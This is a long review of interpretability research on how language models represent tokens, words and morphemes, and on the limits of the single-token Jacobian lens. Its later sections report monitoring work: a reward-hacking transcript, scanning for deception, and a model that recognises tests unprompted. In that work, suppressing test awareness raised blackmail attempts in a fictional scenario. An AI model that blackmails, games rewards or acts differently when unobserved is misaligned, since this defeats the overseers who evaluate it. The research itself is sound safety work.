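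In all four models Feucht and colleagues tested, the largest effects on the second token were at least three times smaller for random sequences than for names. This suggests that the heads don't pass this test merely by carrying a list of upcoming tokens. Even for names, the effects were tiny. The best concept head in Llama-2-7b raised the probability of the second token by an average of 0.0011, about ten times as much as the next best head. The score is useful for ranking heads, but it doesn't show that any one of them can copy a word by itself.

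The two kinds of head also attend to different places. When Llama-2-7b is about to copy "windowpane", which it receives as "window" + "p" + "ane", its token heads attend to "window", the next token it has to produce. Its concept heads attend to "ane", the last token, where the model has presumably assembled the whole word. Some heads attend to both.

### What fails when each kind of head is disabled

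Feucht and colleagues next disabled groups of heads by replacing their outputs with averages from ordinary text, a procedure called ablation. They gave the models lists of ten words followed by a parallel list to complete, such as French words with their English translations. Llama-2-7b showed the following pattern:

| Task | Without concept heads | Without token heads |
|---|---|---|
| Translation, synonyms, antonyms | Accuracy falls sharply | Little change |
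| Copying nonsense | Little change | Accuracy falls sharply |
| Copying English words | Little change | Little change |

Either kind of head can copy English words on its own, so the model seems to have two parallel routes. The split was weaker for single-token words, where the next token is also the end of the word.

Llama-3-8b and OLMo-2-7b behaved similarly, although removing OLMo's concept heads also damaged nonsense copying. In Pythia-6.9b, removing token heads also damaged the tasks that depend on meaning. Feucht and colleagues have no good explanation for this, but they note that Pythia was trained on 0.3 trillion tokens and the others on at least 2 trillion, so the two routes may not have separated fully in Pythia. Some of OLMo's best concept heads were token heads earlier in training, which fits that idea, but the pattern was less clear in Pythia.

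Another experiment tested what information the concept heads carry. Feucht and colleagues recorded the outputs of Llama-2-7b's top 80 concept heads while the model was translating the Spanish "niño" ("child") into Italian. When they inserted these outputs into a run in which the model was translating a different word from Japanese into Chinese, it produced the Chinese word for "child", so the heads had changed the meaning of the answer but not its language. A different group of heads helps the model identify the task. Transferring their outputs from a French–English prompt into a German–Russian one changed the language of the answer to English without changing its meaning, though this didn't work for every pair of languages.

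### How good is the comparison with dyslexia?

Feucht and colleagues took the idea of two routes from research on reading aloud. In that theory, readers can recognise a familiar word as a whole or convert its letters into sounds. (The dual-route models of complex words concern morphemes instead of sounds.) Much of the evidence comes from people with brain injuries. In deep dyslexia, people still understand written words but make errors of meaning when they read them aloud, such as one patient who read "canary" as "parrot" and "college" as "school". In surface dyslexia, people can't read words without first sounding them out.

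A model without its token heads behaves somewhat like the first group. With 32 of these heads disabled, Llama-2-7b paraphrased a literary sentence instead of repeating it exactly, changing "in many cases" to "many times". Llama-3-8b rewrote a Python loop as an equivalent one-line expression. The other three models also changed the code, but their versions weren't equivalent to the original.

The comparison with human reading is useful for describing two failures that can occur separately, but less convincing as an account of shared mechanisms. One human reading route converts letters into sounds, which lets people pronounce words they have never seen. Token heads only reproduce a symbol that is already in the text, which is closer to copying letters by hand.

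The errors also differ. The patient misread single, familiar words, whereas Llama-2-7b without its token heads could still copy English words from a list. Its changes appeared in running text, where it mostly rephrased and only occasionally replaced a word with a synonym. An ordinary language model with a weakened ability to copy might do that simply because it is good at continuing text plausibly. Feucht and colleagues also chose 32 heads because that number produced paraphrases without stopping the copying altogether, whereas the damage from a stroke is less selective.

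### Token and word information in one vector

The ablations separate the two kinds of unit by attention head. Feucht, Wallace and Bau (2025), in *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces*, asked whether they can also be separated within a single vector. An attention head reads only part of the information in a vector, and its learned weights determine which part. The researchers added up these weights for the top 80 concept heads:

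concept lens = sum of (output weights × value weights) over the 80 heads

An attention head's value weights select what it reads, and its output weights determine how it writes the result back. Multiplying a word's vector by a matrix that combines these weights from the concept heads should keep the kind of information those heads normally copy. A token lens does the same with the top 80 token heads.

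The lenses were tested on analogies, such as whether Athens − Greece + China gives a vector closest to Beijing. The right word was nearest 47% of the time with Llama-2-7b's unmodified vectors and 80% with the concept lens. The token lens did better on changes of spelling, such as coding − code + dance = dancing. Both lenses worked for plural nouns, which differ from singular ones in meaning as well as spelling. Only the token lens worked for verb forms such as "searches", where the "-es" mostly marks agreement with the subject.

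The sum of 80 heads can draw on all 4,096 dimensions, so neither lens strictly isolates a subspace (a limited set of directions within the full vector). But accuracy held up when the researchers kept only the 256 strongest directions of each lens, so the useful information seems to occupy a smaller space. They didn't measure how much the concept and token spaces overlap. The test was fairly easy, since the nearest word was chosen only from the other words in the same task, and it covered only one model. For comparatives and superlatives, such as "bigger" and "greatest", the selected heads did no better than all the heads together.

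There is good evidence that one model can represent both token-level and word-level units at once. In Llama-2-7b, different attention heads copy the two kinds of unit, and these heads attend to different positions. Vectors also encode the two kinds in at least partly different directions. The task determines which unit matters, since nonsense can only be copied token by token, while translation depends mostly on meaning. The separation is less clear in Pythia, so it may depend on how a model was trained.

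The units that concept heads copy don't correspond one-to-one with token sequences. Llama-2-7b receives "cardinals" as "card" + "inals", and when Feucht and colleagues applied the concept lens to the vector at "inals", the output was related to sports, Catholicism or birds, depending on the prompt. The "niño" experiment also suggests that words in different languages can share one representation. A list of token sequences, such as the one the erasure score produces, would therefore have a single entry for "cardinals", although the model distinguishes three meanings, and separate entries for "niño" and "child", although the model may use the same representation for both.

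## Do language models represent the parts of words?

A model can treat "cardinals" as one word and still represent that it is plural. The word's vector might contain separate information about its morphemes, the stem "cardinal" and the suffix "-s". Or the model might represent "cardinals" only as a whole and handle new words by their resemblance to similar words. Both kinds of model could write correct plurals, so correct output is weak evidence that a model uses morphemes.

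### How often tokens match morphemes

Tokens give a model little help in finding morphemes. *Space-Aware Subword Tokenisation and Complex Word Processing in Language Models* (Gow-Smith, 2025) shows that the tokenizers of GPT-4 and Llama 3 split "unbeatable" into "un", "be" and "atable", and "unequal" into "une" and "qual". They split "unicycle" into "un" and "icycle", which gives it the wrong prefix.

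Gow-Smith blames the way tokenizers handle spaces. Most of them attach the space before a word to the word's first token, so "un" at the start of a word and "un" in the middle of one are different vocabulary entries with separate counts. This mainly affects prefixes, because they come right after the space. When Gow-Smith changed three tokenizers to make every space its own token, the tokenizers split words at morpheme boundaries more often, especially in words with prefixes.

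The procedure for applying a vocabulary also affects how well tokens match morphemes. Byte-pair encoding normally applies its merges in the order it learned them. *Greed is All You Need* (Uzan, Schmidt and colleagues, 2024) shows that this splits "ultramodern" into "ul", "tr", "am", "od" and "ern", because the tokenizer merges "a" and "m" early on. The same vocabulary contains "ultra" and "modern", and repeatedly taking the longest matching token from the left produces both. On lists of English words, switching to this method raised agreement with the correct morphemes from 0.63 to 0.86, where 1 is perfect.

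In *Evaluating Morphological Alignment of Tokenizers in 70 Languages*, Arnett, Hudspeth and O'Connor (2025) measured tokenizers' recall and precision in finding morphemes. Splitting "books" into "boo", "k" and "s", for example, finds the one true boundary but adds a false one, which lowers precision. Across five widely used tokenizers, recall ranged from 0.33 to 0.56 and precision from 0.11 to 0.23. Llama 2's tokenizer had the highest recall, probably because it cuts words into many pieces.

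These scores cover only words that can be split into consecutive morphemes. Arabic forms "kataba" ("he wrote") and "kātib" ("writer") by putting different vowels between the consonants of the root k-t-b, so no token made of adjacent letters can match the root.

### Does better alignment improve a model?

Arnett and colleagues compared their alignment scores with the performance of existing models on seven tasks. Alignment explained at most 2.4% of the variation in performance, and the correlation was slightly negative. But these models differ in many other ways, so a fairer test is to train models that differ only in their tokenizers.

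Vemula, Sharma and Krishnamurthy (2025), in *Rethinking Tokenization for Rich Morphology*, did this with 72 small models of Telugu, Hindi and English. They compared byte-pair encoding with Unigram, which starts from a large vocabulary, discards entries and then splits each word in the most probable way. In some versions, another program first cut the words into likely morphemes. Telugu words have many forms because the language often strings several suffixes together. The table gives average scores on the Telugu tasks with the largest vocabulary.

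| Tokenizer | No morpheme step | Morphemes guessed from text | Morphemes from a Telugu analyser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Byte-pair encoding | 65.8 | 67.3 | 65.6 |
| Unigram | 77.3 | 75.6 | 74.3 |

Guessing morphemes before applying byte-pair encoding raised the score by 1.5 points, while switching from byte-pair encoding to plain Unigram raised it by 11.5. Better alignment was associated with moderately better results on tasks that depend on grammar, such as labelling parts of speech.

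Alignment seems to matter most for complex words. Gow-Smith trained models with standard and space-aware tokenizers and had them classify complex words from internet forums. The models with space-aware tokenizers did better in German, English and Finnish, but not consistently in Turkish. Gow-Smith suggests that each informative piece of a Turkish word nearly always occurs either only at the start of words or only later in them, so having separate entries for the two positions does little harm. The space-aware tokenizers made no significant difference on general language tasks. As in Nair and Resnik's reading-time models, averaging over ordinary text can hide the effect of bad splits.

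The way a word is split into tokens doesn't determine whether a model represents its parts. A model that receives "unequal" as "une" + "qual" could still learn that the word contains a negative prefix, and a model that receives "un" + "equal" could simply memorise the combination.

### Rules or resemblance?

*Derivational Morphology Reveals Analogical Generalization in Large Language Models* (Hofmann, Weissweiler and colleagues, 2024) examines how GPT-J, an open model with six billion parameters, forms nouns from adjectives it has never seen. English adjectives ending in "-able" usually take "-ity", and those ending in "-ish" usually take "-ness". Adjectives ending in "-ive" or "-ous" are less predictable. The researchers made up 50 adjectives with each ending, such as "tegornable", "friquish", "cormasive" and "momogorous", and checked that neither the adjectives nor the possible nouns appeared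 in GPT-J's training text. They then recorded which noun GPT-J gave a higher probability.

They compared GPT-J's choices with those of two much simpler programs, which learned from real adjectives and nouns in the same training text. One program extracts rules, such as "add '-ity' after '-tive'", and applies the most reliable rule that fits. The other stores every example and chooses the suffix whose examples have the highest total similarity to the new word. Each program had one version that counted every word once and another that counted every occurrence. The table shows how often each version agreed with GPT-J.

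| Adjective ending | Rules, words | Rules, occurrences | Analogy, words | Analogy, occurrences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| -able | 89.3% | 89.3% | 89.3% | 89.3% |
| -ish | 99.7% | 99.7% | 99.7% | 99.7% |
| -ive | 65.8% | 66.2% | 62.2% | 68.8% |
| -ous | 65.7% | 61.3% | 61.0% | 70.3% |

Rules and analogy predict the same nouns for the regular endings, so those endings can't distinguish the two explanations. The predictions differ for the made-up adjective "pepulative". The rule programs choose "pepulativity", while GPT-J and the analogical program that counts occurrences prefer "pepulativeness". The analogical program does so because "manipulativeness" appears 1,544 times in the training text and "manipulativity" only 26 times.

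Hofmann and colleagues conclude that GPT-J forms these nouns by analogy with stored examples. The comparison supports this less firmly than they suggest. Even the best program disagreed with GPT-J on about 30% of the unpredictable adjectives, although there were only two possible answers. For "-ive", its lead over the better rule program was not statistically significant.

Their second argument concerns regular nouns that GPT-J had seen. If a rule produced "selfishness", GPT-J's confidence in that noun shouldn't depend on how often it had met it. The researchers took adjectives for which the training text contained only one of the two nouns and measured

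confidence = log P(noun in the training text) − log P(the other noun)

GPT-J was more confident in nouns that occurred more than 100 times than in those that occurred at most ten times. This held for all ten adjective endings they tested, including the most regular ones, although the effect was smaller where GPT-J was already confident. They infer that GPT-J stores the derived nouns and doesn't use a rule for any of the endings.

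The result counts against a model that applies a rule and stores nothing about individual words. But a model, like a person, might apply a general pattern and also memorize frequent nouns. Frequency effects can also arise without a separate entry for each word.

Hofmann and colleagues also asked 22 English speakers to choose between the nouns. For the "-ive" adjectives, the analogical program that counted each word once matched the majority choice 76% of the time, compared with 63% for GPT-J and 44% for GPT-4. People seem to generalise from the number of different words that follow a pattern, whereas the two models give more weight to words that occur often. Both models are old, so current ones may not show this difference.

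### Directions and maps inside the model

Researchers can also look for morphological information in a model's vectors. Li and Subramani (2025), in *Model Internal Sleuthing*, trained linear probes on 25 models to identify each word's inflection, such as plural or past tense. Accuracy in English stayed near 90–100% across all layers. In Turkish, where words can carry many suffixes, it was about 80–90%.

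A probe might score well by memorising which words are plural. Li and Subramani therefore gave each word form a random label and trained the same kind of probe to predict it. The probes for real inflections were 40 to 60 percentage points more accurate than these controls. Probes for the base word, such as "walk" for "walked", were barely more accurate than their controls, so their high accuracy in early layers could come from memorisation.

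The researchers also tried to change a word's inflection by adding a vector, for example the average difference between "-ing" and "-ed" forms. This usually changed the probe's prediction for "jumped". But they measured success with the probe itself, so the experiment doesn't show that the model would then treat the word as "jumping".

Solinsky and Pakhomov (2026), in *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models*, tested how features for grammatical number affect a model's output. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites each vector as a short list of active features. The small model Pythia-70M produced singular verbs, such as "is" instead of "are", when they removed the "plural" features from a plural subject. The "singular" features had less effect, which suggests that the model marks plurals and treats singular as the default. Two larger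 models gave similar results.

One example prompt is "the men in the park", and "men" has no plural suffix, so the features seem to represent the grammatical idea of plural rather than the morpheme "-s". Altering some of the other features on plural nouns did not affect the verb. A probe could have used those features to identify plurals even though the model didn't need them for agreement.

A suffix might also correspond to an operation on a word's vector. Xia and Kalita (2025), in *Linear Relational Decoding of Morphology in Language Models*, tested this by prompting GPT-J with examples of a relation, such as singular and plural nouns, and approximating its computation as

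output vector ≈ W · s

The vector s represents the starting word at a middle layer. The matrix W measures how small changes in s affect the model's final vector, averaged over other word pairs with the same relation. Multiplying s by W gave the same top token as GPT-J 90% of the time for 14 morphological relations, but only 40% of the time for other relations, such as those based on factual knowledge. In Llama-7b, it reached 56% for plurals across German, French, Hungarian and Portuguese.

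Adding a fixed vector to s did not reproduce the morphological relations. This is evidence against the simplest account, in which a model adds the same "-er" vector to the vector for any verb. However, s comes from a middle layer and the output comes from the last one, so a fixed vector would also have to correct for any differences between those layers. Xia and Kalita did not test whether GPT-J itself uses anything like W.

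### A test with artificial tokens

The best evidence of a general pattern comes from Kim and Lee's *How Do Language Models Represent and Use Phonological Information for Allomorph Selection?* (2026), which studies the choice between "a" and "an". This choice depends on the first sound of the next word. Kim and Lee trained a classifier on the input embeddings of words like "banana" and "apple", whose spelling matches their sound, then tested it on exceptions such as "university" and "hour". Across three models, it classified 129 of 132 exceptions correctly, using a single direction in the embeddings.

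They then created tokens that no model had seen:

new embedding = random embedding without d + α · d

The random part resembled a real word's embedding, and α set how strongly the token resembled words that begin with a vowel sound. The models translated a Chinese sentence containing the new token into English, and they switched from "a" to "an" as α increased. The same method worked for a Turkish suffix meaning "in" or "at", whose vowel changes to match the vowel before it, and for similar choices in Korean, Italian and French.

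The models could not have memorised an article for a token that didn't exist. They might still have chosen the article by analogy with real words that the new token resembled along d. But an analogy that depends on only one shared property is hard to distinguish from a general rule. Kim and Lee do not claim that the models apply a symbolic rule. Changing α had little consistent effect when they asked the models directly whether the new noun began with a vowel sound, so the models may not be able to report the property that guides their choice.

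Simpler checks could easily miss such a direction. *Kronecker Embeddings* (2026) examined the embeddings of six models and found that they group a word with its spelling variants rather than its morphological relatives. These groupings depend on the whole vector, whereas the choice between "a" and "an" depends mostly on one direction in it. The "a" or "an" experiment shows that models can select the right form of a morpheme, but not that they divide an existing word into morphemes.

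### When stored words look like morphemes

Made-up drug names show how hard it is to infer a morpheme from behaviour. Mo, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *What's in a Name?*, invented names such as "dimicillin", which has the ending of real antibiotics like ampicillin. Models often treated it as a real antibiotic. To find out whether real names work the same way, the researchers replaced the stem, the ending or both, and measured the probability of the correct definition. Their score for the ending is

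affix score = (P(made-up stem + real ending) − P(both made up)) / (P(real name) − P(both made up))

Suppose these probabilities are 0.7 with only the real ending, 0.2 with neither part and 0.9 with the real name. The ending alone raises the probability by 0.5 and the full name raises it by 0.7, so the ending accounts for 71% of the effect. Qwen2.5-7B relies on different units for different tasks. On multiple-choice questions, the ending had the largest influence for 206 of 653 drugs, and the combination of stem and ending had the largest influence for 157. When the question was whether the drug was real, the ending mattered most for 110 drugs and the combination for 187.

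A model could get a high affix score without representing "-cillin". If it stored only whole names, such as ampicillin, it could still give the same answer for "dimicillin" because the names are similar. Drug names are also an unusually favourable case, because an international system assigns many of their endings to particular classes of drug. Even so, few endings worked reliably when Mo and colleagues attached them to ten made-up stems.

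The opposite inference, from word-specific information to whole-word storage, is also risky. Houghton, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Everyone Was Right*, divided the vectors of words used in different grammatical classes into parts:

word in class = overall average + word effect + class effect + interaction

The interaction is what is left after subtracting the other terms. Suppose one entry of the vector is 2 for "walk" as a noun and 6 as a verb, and 4 and 12 for "talk". The overall average is 6, the effect of "walk" is −2 and the effect of being a verb is +3. These add up to 7 for "walk" as a verb, but the actual value is 6, so the interaction is −1.

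Houghton and colleagues found interactions in all six language models they studied, and these grew in later layers. They also trained small networks on an artificial language in which words and classes had only separate effects. Networks with a nonlinear step still developed a detectable, though usually tiny, interaction in 45% of runs, compared with the 5% expected by chance. Networks can therefore develop information specific to a combination even when they don't need to memorise anything about it.

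Interference between grammatical forms is also ambiguous. In German, "der" is the article for masculine subjects and for feminine nouns in some other roles. In *Understanding or Memorizing?*, Drechsel, Bytyqi and Herbold (2026) calculated changes to a model's weights that would swap two articles for one combination of gender and role. These changes often affected unrelated combinations, and the researchers take this as evidence that models partly memorise articles. But a model with separate rules might still use the same last step to produce the word "der". Changing that step would affect every rule that leads to it.

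A more decisive experiment would disable the proposed representation of an affix, such as the "-er" in "cleaner". If the model uses the suffix as a unit, this should also impair its handling of "teacher" and of new words with the same suffix, but not of "corner", which only appears to contain it. Solinsky and Pakhomov's work on plurals comes closest to this, but they targeted a grammatical feature that English can also express without a suffix.

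## What does a single-token readout miss?

A lens that can return only single tokens can't return "northeastern" or "Czech Republic", even if the model treats each as a unit. The effect of this limit is easiest to see in a lens that otherwise works well, because a crude formula can't explain all of its failures. Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic introduced such a lens, the Jacobian lens (J-lens), in July 2026. Their paper, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, tests it mainly on Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of the company's commercial models.

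### How the J-lens works

The logit lens treats the remaining layers as if they added nothing. The J-lens estimates what those layers usually do to a vector:

1. Gurnee and colleagues run the model on a prompt and take the vector h at one layer and one token position. They calculate how a tiny change to each number in h would change each number in the final layer's vector, both at that position and at every later one. In calculus, such a table of effects is a Jacobian.
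2. They average these tables over all positions and over 1,000 prompts of 128 tokens each. This gives one matrix, J, for each layer.
3. To read a new vector, they multiply it by J and then apply the model's usual last steps.

In symbols,

J = average of ∂(final vector at position t′) / ∂(h at position t), for all t′ ≥ t and all prompts

J-lens(h) = LayerNorm(J h) · W

If J left every vector unchanged, this would be the logit lens.

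Averaging separates what a state generally makes the model likely to say from its effect in one context. Take the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". A stronger representation of a spider makes "8" more likely here, but in most other texts it should make words like "spider" more likely, and the average keeps that common effect. The J-lens shows "spider" in the middle layers for this prompt, although the word appears in neither the question nor the answer.

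Each token also has its own J-lens vector,

v = Jᵀ u

where u is the token's column of W, adjusted for the last rescaling. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) explains that v points in the direction that raises the token's score fastest, on average across contexts. Researchers can use these vectors to change a state as well as to read it. When Gurnee and colleagues swapped the "spider" component of the model's vectors for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6.

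There are more tokens than dimensions, so sums of J-lens vectors could produce almost any state. Gurnee and colleagues therefore limit each sum to a few vectors, usually 25 at most, with no negative weights. They call the set of states built this way the J-space. It accounts for at most 10% of the variation in the model's vectors, but it strongly affects what the model reports. In one experiment, they split each concept's vector into a J-space part and a remainder. Swapping the J-space parts of two concepts put the new concept among the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they swapped the remainders.

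J-lens readouts make little sense in roughly the first third of the layers. Llama-2-7b rebuilds most split words within the first fifth of its layers, so if Claude models are similar, the J-lens is poorly suited to showing how they rebuild these words.

### Comparing three lenses

The tuned lens also corrects for differences between layers, but it learns the correction from data:

Tuned lens(h) = LayerNorm(A h + b) · W

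Training adjusts the matrix A and the vector b at each layer until the lens's prediction is as close as possible to the model's final prediction.

Gurnee and colleagues compared the three lenses on six sets of prompts, covering two-step questions, word associations, translation, arithmetic, rhymes and misspellings. In each prompt, the model had to work out a known intermediate concept that appeared in neither the input nor the predicted output. The researchers counted how often this concept was among a lens's top k tokens at any layer, and combined the results for different values of k into one score.

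The J-lens had the highest score on all six sets. Its lead over the logit lens was modest for two-step questions and associations but substantial for the other four. The tuned lens came last. For a question whose answer was "red", the J-lens showed "color", then "Mars", then "red" at successively later layers. The tuned lens showed "red" from 38% of the way through the model, and the logit lens returned fragments such as "vah" until 58%.

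The tuned lens does badly here because it is trained to predict the model's output. If states about Mars usually lead to "red", it can learn to report "red" instead of "Mars". Of the three lenses, the tuned lens is the best at predicting the next token and the J-lens is the worst, so prediction accuracy is a poor guide to how well a lens shows intermediate steps. Removing J-lens vectors also changed the model's output on two-step questions about twice as much as removing the other lenses' vectors.

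Every intermediate concept in this comparison was a single-token word, so the right answer was on every lens's list. This made the comparison fair, but the scores measure only how well each formula selects from the list, not how often the right answer is missing from it.

### Does the J-lens work on other models?

Anthropic invited outside experts to review the work and published their responses as *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026). One reviewer, Neel Nanda, who leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, reproduced some of the findings on an open model, Qwen 3.6 27B, using only 25 prompts. Nanda considers the paper strong evidence that models store intermediate results in a form that many later computations can use. But he thinks it highly unlikely that those intermediate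 results correspond one-to-one with tokens, and he expects the J-lens to be better at suggesting hypotheses than at confirming them.

Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, rebuilt the J-lens on Qwen3-8B and ran it on the same six tasks. An intermediate concept appeared in the top ten tokens at an average of 18.7 combinations of layer and position per prompt, which rose to 22.1 when they built J from only the 20% of position pairs with the strongest effects. The J-lens clearly recovers intermediates in another family of models, but they didn't test the other two lenses, so whether it outperforms them there is unknown.

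Yan and colleagues also worked out what J approximates. If the vectors at a layer followed a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution, then

J = Cov(y, h) · Cov(h)⁻¹

where y is the average of the final-layer vectors from the current position onwards and Cov stands for covariance. This is the formula for the best linear prediction of y from h. Real vectors aren't Gaussian and the remaining layers aren't linear. Both errors grow with distance from the output, which may be why the J-lens fails in early layers.

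Under the formula, the J-lens is a linear fit like the tuned lens, so the two look more similar than one might expect. One remaining difference is that the J-lens accounts for all later positions, while the tuned lens predicts only the next token. Nanda notes that versions of the J-lens that ignore later positions do only slightly better than the logit lens, which suggests that including those positions explains much of the J-lens's success.

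An attempt to reproduce the J-lens's advantage over the logit lens failed on the two smallest versions of GPT-2. The logit lens ranked the model's own next token higher at all 11 layers tested in the smaller version and at 22 of 23 in the larger one. More data and different settings didn't reverse the result. This counts less against the J-lens because Gurnee and colleagues also found it worse at predicting the next token. However, the J-lens also lost on tokens up to five places further ahead, where it should have had an advantage. The experiment didn't look for unspoken intermediate concepts, and the logit lens works unusually well on GPT-2. Still, the result is a good reason not to assume that the J-lens improves on the logit lens in small models.

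### Concepts that have no token

The main limit, as Gurnee and colleagues state, is that the J-lens can name only concepts that have a single-token name. When Claude Opus 4.5 read fabricated search results, the readout included "fake", "injection", "prompt" and "fraud". A reader has to recognise that "prompt" and "injection" together refer to an attack that hides instructions in a text. Other concepts may be spread over so many tokens that no reader could identify them.

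A test of this effect used 126 questions, each with an unspoken intermediate word one to four tokens long. The J-lens usually had single-token intermediates in its top ten, but its success fell sharply as the intermediates got longer. For "photosynthesis", the best it could do was "phot". Averaging the scores of a word's tokens didn't help. A variant of the lens that can name whole words did about equally well at every length, so the drop wasn't simply due to the model failing to work out the longer words.

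Nanda's replication provides a comparison, because Qwen's tokenizer has many Chinese tokens that each represent a whole phrase. On ambiguous text, such as the first line of what turns out to be a poem, the J-lens returned tokens meaning "what does it mean" and "this sentence". Words such as "song" or "poem" appeared shortly afterwards. Suppressing the vectors for these phrases made the model worse at working out the context. These preliminary results suggest that the tokenizer determines which of a model's concepts researchers can see. Nanda suspects that models with mostly English vocabularies also represent these concepts, although the lens has no single token for them.

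Gurnee and colleagues also expect the limit to explain some of their failed interventions. In one experiment, they asked a model about a country's capital, language and continent while swapping that country's J-lens vector for another's. The answers changed as intended in 42 of 48 cases, but the same procedure with number words failed in all 48. The model may process small numbers outside the J-space, or represent them along directions that don't match the vectors for the number tokens. To separate these explanations, researchers could estimate a direction for each number without the lens, then test whether the model can report it and use it in many tasks, as it can with J-space contents.

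The lack of a single-token name can't explain every failure. Number words have tokens, so failures there would come from a poor match between token and concept. In a separate set of 50 two-step questions, every intermediate had a single-token name, and swaps still failed 30% of the time in Sonnet 4.5.

### Features with no clear readout

The J-lens can also describe directions that other methods have found. Gurnee and colleagues applied it to the features of sparse autoencoders. They scored every token against each feature's direction and measured how sharply the scores peaked:

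excess kurtosis = average of ((score − mean) / standard deviation)⁴ − 3

The result is near 0 for a bell curve and large when a few tokens score far above the rest. One feature, labelled "numeric constraints and ranges", reached 20.9, and its top tokens were "limits", "Limit" and similar forms. A feature for the first digit of a page range in an academic citation reached 0.5, and its top tokens were unrelated to page numbers.

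Excluding features that merely trigger the next word, only about 15% of features had a sharply peaked readout, even at the best layer. Gurnee and colleagues describe the low-scoring features as mostly syntax and bookkeeping that encode "no nameable concept". But a name can be longer than one token, as "the first digit of a page range" is. A diffuse readout could mean either that people have no name for what a feature represents or that its name is a phrase. Scoring the same features against a list that includes phrases would help distinguish these cases.

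A sharp peak is not conclusive either, since a feature for prompt injection might peak at "prompt" and "injection". The 15% is therefore not an estimate of what share of a model's concepts have names. It also depends on the threshold and on how well the autoencoder has divided the model's states.

Another measurement suggests that tokens are an imperfect match even for features with sharp readouts. The model's MLPs amplify J-lens vectors up to about ten times as strongly as random directions, but in the first layers with meaningful readouts, they amplify the 1% of features with the sharpest peaks even more. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that these features may be closer to the directions the model uses because they don't have to line up with single tokens.

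### Concepts that have a token but don't appear

A concept can also be missing from the readout even when a suitable token exists. Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude to continue passages with fixed-width lines. It broke its lines in about the right places, so it must have kept track of their length, but no number tokens appeared in the readout. When they asked for the length of a line, numbers appeared at twenty positions and the model answered 46. Swapping the forties for the sixties changed this answer to 65, but the equivalent swap didn't affect where the model broke its lines.

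A single-token readout can miss grammatical tense in the same way. A sentence in the past tense strongly activated a probe for tense, but "past" ranked low in the J-lens readout. Gurnee and colleagues conclude that models handle routine tasks without putting the relevant information into the J-space. A longer list of names wouldn't fix this, because the information isn't in the form that the lens detects.

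### An audit of 18 claims

To test how much these gaps matter in practice, Gurnee and colleagues had an AI agent investigate six transcripts of Claude Opus 4.6. The agent judged 18 claims about what the model had represented internally, such as that it had planned a rhyme in advance. It could request a readout at any token position. In one condition it received the top 25 J-lens tokens from a single layer, and in another it received free-text descriptions of the model's internal state, generated by a natural-language autoencoder. A language model graded each answer out of ten, half for correctness and half for the quality of the evidence.

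The J-lens did about as well as free text on four of the six transcripts. The other two gave these average scores:

| Transcript | J-lens | Free text |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | 4.5 | 10.0 |
| Language switching | 6.0 | 9.9 |

In the reward-hacking transcript, the model saw a scoring function that rewarded even numbers. The user then asked for a random odd number, and the model answered 42. One claim concerned whether the model registered that its answer achieved a hidden goal, and whether it suspected a test. The J-lens returned "reward", "contestant" and "rejection", which the agent called weak and ambiguous evidence. Besides lacking a single-token name, "My answer achieved a hidden goal" states how several things are related, which an unordered list of words can't express even if it includes phrases.

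In the language-switching transcript, a user wrote in English about drinking vodka at 3 a.m. and the model replied in Russian. One claim is that the model represented the user as Russian from the start, before the word "vodka". The J-lens showed no Russian-related tokens that early. The single-token limit probably doesn't explain their absence, because "Russian" is an ordinary word and the J-lens readily returns "Spanish" for Spanish passages. The information may have been at a layer the agent couldn't see, or in a form the J-lens doesn't detect.

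The content that the single-token readout seemed to miss may also not have been there at all. Gurnee and colleagues established the correct answers from free-text readouts, so a score near 10 partly shows that the free-text method agrees with itself. They acknowledge that this method may be unreliable. With only six transcripts, the audit is better evidence that the J-lens is useful than that free text is more accurate.

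### Using the J-lens to monitor a model

Once researchers have calculated J, each readout takes one matrix multiplication per layer, so developers could scan many transcripts for signs of deception or other misconduct. Gurnee and colleagues recommend the J-lens as one tool for this, but they don't think it is enough by itself. A plan might not show up clearly if its central concept has no single-token name, and a harmful behaviour that had become routine might bypass the J-space. A readout without warning signs is therefore weak evidence that a model is behaving well.

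A suspicious word in the readout doesn't prove misconduct either. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) warn in their survey of interpretability research, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, that methods of this kind mainly show what information researchers can extract from a state, not whether the model uses it. In the J-lens experiments, for example, "Spanish" appeared in the readout whenever the model read a Spanish passage. Swapping it for "French" changed the model's answer about the language, but the model still continued the passage in Spanish.

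Researchers can partly work around the single-token limit if they know what they are looking for. No token means "this is a test of my behaviour", so Gurnee and colleagues compiled 28 related tokens, including "fake", "scenario" and fragments such as "fict", "hypoth" and "evalu". They removed the matching directions while Sonnet 4.5 was in a fictional scenario that gave it an opportunity to blackmail someone. The share of responses in which it wrote that the situation was a test fell from 71% to 3%, and blackmail attempts rose from 0 to 13 out of 180. Nanda cautions that the intervention may work partly by stopping the model from writing words about tests, which would affect what it wrote next. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) similarly adds up the probabilities of groups of tokens to detect when a model recognises a test without saying so.

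A short list can also produce many false alarms. Gurnee and colleagues built a detector that compares the scores of two words, "fictional" and "simulation", with those of 100 unrelated words. They checked it against free-text readouts, which had flagged 198 of about 94,000 positions as showing unspoken awareness of a test. The detector separated flagged from unflagged positions with an AUROC of 0.85. With that AUROC, a threshold that caught 80% of the flagged positions might also catch about a quarter of the others. That would produce roughly 160 correct detections and more than 23,000 false alarms, so a developer would need a second method to check the results.

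## How can the readout vocabulary distort what it reports?

The words that a single-token readout returns can also mislead. They may be fragments of longer words, several versions of one word, or the nearest substitute for something the vocabulary has no word for. Either the tool or the model can be the cause, and a reader usually can't tell which from the words alone.

### Fragments that look like words

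In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, the readout for the fabricated search results listed "prompt", "injection" and "poison". Readers who know about attacks on AI systems will pair "injection" with "prompt", but others might pair it with "poison" and think of a murder.

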